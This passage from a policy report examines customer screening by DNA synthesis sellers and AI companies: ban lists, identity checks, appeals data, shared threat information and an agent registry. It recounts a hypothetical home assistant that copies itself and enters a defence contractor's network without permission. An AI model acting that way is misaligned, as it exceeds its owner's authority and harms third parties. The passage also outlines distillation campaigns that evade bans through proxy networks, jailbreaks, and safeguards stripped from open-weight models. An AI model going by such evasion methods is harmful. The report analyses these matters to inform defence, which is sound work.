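If one seller in five doesn't screen, the shared record helps only a little, because those sellers won't consult it. Once every seller screens, the record removes almost two-thirds of the remaining risk. These figures are only illustrative, because real buyers don't choose sellers at random, but they suggest that a shared record would work best alongside a legal duty to screen. It would also need good identity checks, since a refused buyer could return under another name, as listed companies have done to get round the Entity List.

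Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already tell one another when they refuse an export. For synthetic DNA, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that the White House science office bring government and industry together to design a way for sellers to share data on customers who may be fraudulent or malicious.

*Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "safe harbour" network in which companies could share such information without fear of penalties. The paper compares it with a network through which American aviation companies pool safety data. Analysts could look for suspicious patterns across companies, estimate how often these occur, and find sequences that some sellers flag and others don't.

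Their network would hold orders as well as refusals, because refusals alone can't be used to find a buyer who divides an order among several sellers when none of them sees the whole order or has refused any part of it. The rule on rented computing power has the same weakness. Senator Cotton's bill would require checks across companies to find divided orders.

### What a shared record would cost

Pooling orders is far more intrusive than pooling refusals. A drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on, and many sequences are trade secrets. A central store of orders would attract thieves, including people who wanted to learn what the sellers flag. Seltzer and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible and protecting it with strict agreements and security controls.

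Because sellers compete with one another, jointly refusing a customer could raise antitrust problems, and privacy laws limit what they may disclose about a person. Mistrust between the United States and China makes it even harder for sellers in the two countries to share information, although large Chinese producers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium.

The customer has the most to lose from a mistake. At present, a researcher whom one company wrongly refuses can explain the order to another. With a shared record, other sellers could repeat the error, and the weak evidence that Carter and colleagues describe makes errors likely, particularly for people outside rich countries and well-known institutions. A safe harbour could make this worse by protecting the seller from the customer's legal claim. Companies on the US Entity List can at least petition for removal, and AI companies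 that share information about banned users will have to decide whether to offer those users a similar way to appeal.

A narrower record could avoid some of these problems. It might contain only the customer's verified identity, the date and a general reason, and expire after a few years. After a match, the second seller would contact the first instead of refusing automatically, and the customer could see the entry and correct it. Such a record would catch fewer people than a full pool of orders because it would miss purchases split among sellers.

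The November policy may provide a partial substitute. It will require verified screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could then notice the same person approaching several companies. But a seller that received a new order from that person would learn of the earlier one only if officials warned it. A screening service might notice sooner, because it can work for many sellers, if their contracts let it compare their customers.

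## Ban lists and identity checks at AI companies

Like DNA companies, companies that sell access to AI models have to decide whom to refuse. They often know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. They have far more customers than DNA companies and fewer rules to follow. Each company bans accounts under its own terms of service, so its ban list works like a private restricted-party list. Some companies also keep lists of approved customers for their most powerful models.

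### Banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its page *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. The company doesn't explain the increase, which could reflect more users, better detection or more mass sign-ups by fraudsters.

Most of the banned accounts probably didn't belong to dangerous people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), the grounds for a ban include repeated violations of the usage policy, signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and being under 18. The published total combines bans of underage users with bans of would-be attackers.

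Banned users can appeal to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 they filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2024 it reversed 1,500 bans, about 4% of the 36,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). If everyone banned in the first half of 2026 were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in those six months. The real number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and fraudsters can open another account instead.

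OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including networks run by scammers, hackers and governments trying to control their populations. One of them, a propaganda operation that probably came from Russia, had returned after an earlier disruption. It was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other models that generate video, so a ban by OpenAI could interrupt only part of its work.

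### Checks on identity, country and ownership

A ban is harder to evade if it applies to a person instead of an account. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity. It had already tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters were using most often to gain access. Payment details can help too, because a hundred customer accounts that share a card are probably connected.

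Anthropic also refuses customers based on their country and ownership. Its terms already excluded China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve. The threshold is nearly the same as in BIS's Affiliates Rule from the same month, but Anthropic's rule applies whether or not the owner is on a government list.

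Anthropic blocks sales to Chinese-owned firms because, it says, Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates. These firms might also use Claude's answers to train competing models. The rule is simple, but it treats a Chinese-owned design studio in Singapore the same as a military supplier. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

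### Approved users for the strongest models

In spring 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. It gave access to approved organisations so that defenders could repair their systems first. It later released Fable, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, to the general public. OpenAI similarly offered its most advanced models to vetted government bodies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. It also gave organisations including British banks a specialist model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to ICAEW, the English accountancy institute.

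On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. About two weeks later it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

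In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider controls that can establish a user's nationality. That would mean collecting identity documents from many ordinary users. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous, since Americans can misuse a model too and most foreigners won't.

Biology is the next candidate for approved access. A researcher may need answers that a public model refuses to give, but a company has to check the researcher's credentials before providing those answers, a task DNA sellers find difficult. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that biology also lacks established channels for companies and government to share information about threats. She wants a joint centre built before a model causes a crisis.

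### Copying a model through false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
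| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for a business customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, hundreds of which sent variations of the same request, sometimes with synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It then traced the accounts to the developers through internet addresses and other technical data. Some industry partners had seen the same behaviour on their own services. Anthropic competes with all three companies, but it gave fairly specific grounds for its accusation.

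Bans did little to stop the campaigns. The developers bought access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced each account Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

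### What companies tell one another

AI companies share information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses in models. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that information on threats can include details of potential "threat actors", the people or groups behind an attack. Members have shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things.

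Since April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to share information about model-copying campaigns, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But the Forum has only six members, none of them smaller companies, so a banned user can look for a developer outside the group.

Companies also share individual leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, banned the operation, and then sent further information to other companies and the authorities.

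The US government opened its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. Its participants pool the software flaws that AI models discover, so that engineers don't waste time checking and fixing the same ones (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). This information lets a bank repair its system, but doesn't help an AI company recognise the person who tried to exploit a flaw.

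### Why there is no common ban list

No AI companies have announced a shared list of banned people. Competition and privacy law make sharing one difficult, as they do for DNA sellers. The competition risk is greatest in the copying cases, where the customers are competitors. Companies can ask US officials for advance guidance, but the answer often takes months, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information.

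Anthropic describes itself as the "data controller" for users' identity documents, a term from European law for the party that decides how personal data is used and is responsible for it. A controller needs a lawful reason to give a user's details to a competitor. A company could also face defamation claims if it wrongly told others that a named customer was planning an attack.

American banks face similar problems, and since 2001 Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has let them share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A bank must first notify the Treasury's financial crimes agency and check that the other bank has done so too. It may use what it learns only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to open an account. If it meets these conditions, the law protects it from lawsuits over the sharing, even if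 it never told the customer.

Information sharing under the banking law is voluntary and does not create a blacklist. One bank asks another about a particular customer, and each makes its own decision. A similar law for AI companies could cover suspected weapons work and serious cyberattacks but leave out copying, which would avoid the hardest competition problem. It would work less well than it does for banks, which must verify who their customers are. A warning about an AI account is of little use if the account has a false name and a disposable email address. The banking law also gives wrongly suspected customers no right to see or correct the information about them. That would be a serious weakness in a law for AI companies, where automatic checks produce many of the suspicions.

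### A million false alarms

Suppose a billion people use AI models and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones.

- **Dangerous users flagged:** 90% of 1,000 is 900.
- **Innocent users flagged:** 0.1% of 999,999,000 is about 1 million.
- **Chance that a flagged user is dangerous:** 900 out of 1,000,900 is about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

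The check produces so many false alarms because dangerous users are rare. Reducing false alarms would greatly improve the odds that a flagged user is dangerous, while catching all 1,000 dangerous users would hardly change them.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number of innocent people | Chance that a flagged user is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 1,100 |
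| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |

A company could have staff review every flagged account before banning anyone. At ten minutes each, a million reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working for a year. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would see over a thousand harmless cases for each dangerous one and might well miss the dangerous one. A second automatic check with the same error rates would leave 810 dangerous users and 1,000 innocent ones flagged, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The mistakes would probably be related, because a novelist or virologist wrongly flagged by one check will tend to be flagged by the next.

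The same check works much better on a smaller group. Suppose 50,000 people apply for access to a biology model and 100 of them are dangerous. The check would flag 90 dangerous applicants and about 50 innocent ones, few enough for experts to interview them all. This is a good argument for requiring approval to use the riskiest abilities. Sharing the results of a mass check between companies would be much more harmful, because a million innocent people could lose access to every major model at once.

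### Resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access to AI models from illegal resellers, according to the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness.

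When someone uses an AI model through a reseller, the AI company can see the reseller's sign-up details and payment card but not who is sending the requests, so checking the account against even a perfect shared list of dangerous people would not identify the user. Identity checks help only if the reseller can't buy or borrow enough real identities. The company can still look for unusual patterns across accounts, as Anthropic did, and bans may make resold access more expensive and less reliable.

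### A register of AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, are also hard for sellers to identify, because they have no passports and can copy themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up its owner's internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, and the home ends up on a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one decided to use the network.

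Arbel and colleagues want agents to act through "algorithmic corporations", companies that people own and AI systems run. These could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The system would work like this:

1. The owner registers the company and discloses who owns it. A national registry gives it a number and stores its public keys, which others use to check its digital signatures.
2. An AI manager receives the private key that creates those signatures. It can give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100.
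3. When an agent wants to buy something, it presents a signed credential. The seller's computer checks it against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the company and its owner.

Such a register would be an approved list, so a seller could refuse any agent that isn't on it. With a ban list, the seller has to recognise a bad customer under every new name.

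The proposal also aims to influence the agents themselves. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and a company that pays damages has less of both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect AI managers to avoid breaking the law and to share control only with agents that have similar goals. They also expect companies whose agents work against one another to run out of money and disappear. Nobody has yet tested this economic prediction on such companies, and it depends on agents planning ahead and responding to losses.

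Registration would eventually have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle never chose to deal with it, some agents would lie, and some sellers would prefer not to ask. Agents that act in public would have to register, and businesses would have to check them. Sellers that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agents caused. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

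An agent that never registered would find it hard to open an account or rent chips, because sellers could not enforce a contract with it. The paper compares a stolen copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, since it can do nothing until someone runs it. But an agent could take over other people's computers, deal with dishonest sellers or pretend to be human. Pretending to be human is the hardest to prevent, because people buying for themselves would face no new checks. A seller would have to tell people from agents before it knew whether to ask for a credential.

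Owners could evade responsibility too. They would normally lose no more than they had invested, so someone who put $1,000 into a company would lose only that amount if its agent caused millions of dollars of damage. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little money for its activities, and should do so readily in these cases. A dishonest owner could also register under someone else's name, much as chip smugglers use straw buyers.

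The proposal is unclear about who could see the owners' names. It calls for public records of ownership, but also compares the credential to a credit card, whose holder stays unknown to the shop unless a legal process reveals the name. As with chip registers, publishing the names would allow outside scrutiny but reduce privacy.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users need no account, so nobody can ban them or check who they are. They can also remove the safeguards. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an OpenAI open-weight model from which other people have stripped most of the restrictions. Registration could limit what an agent built on such a model may buy, but not what it does on its user's own computer.

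Russian hackers are already adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes free hacking tools, such as Artex and Cairn, that appeared in 2026 and make open models more useful to attackers. Restricting a closed model to approved users can therefore give defenders a head start only until an open model can do the same things.
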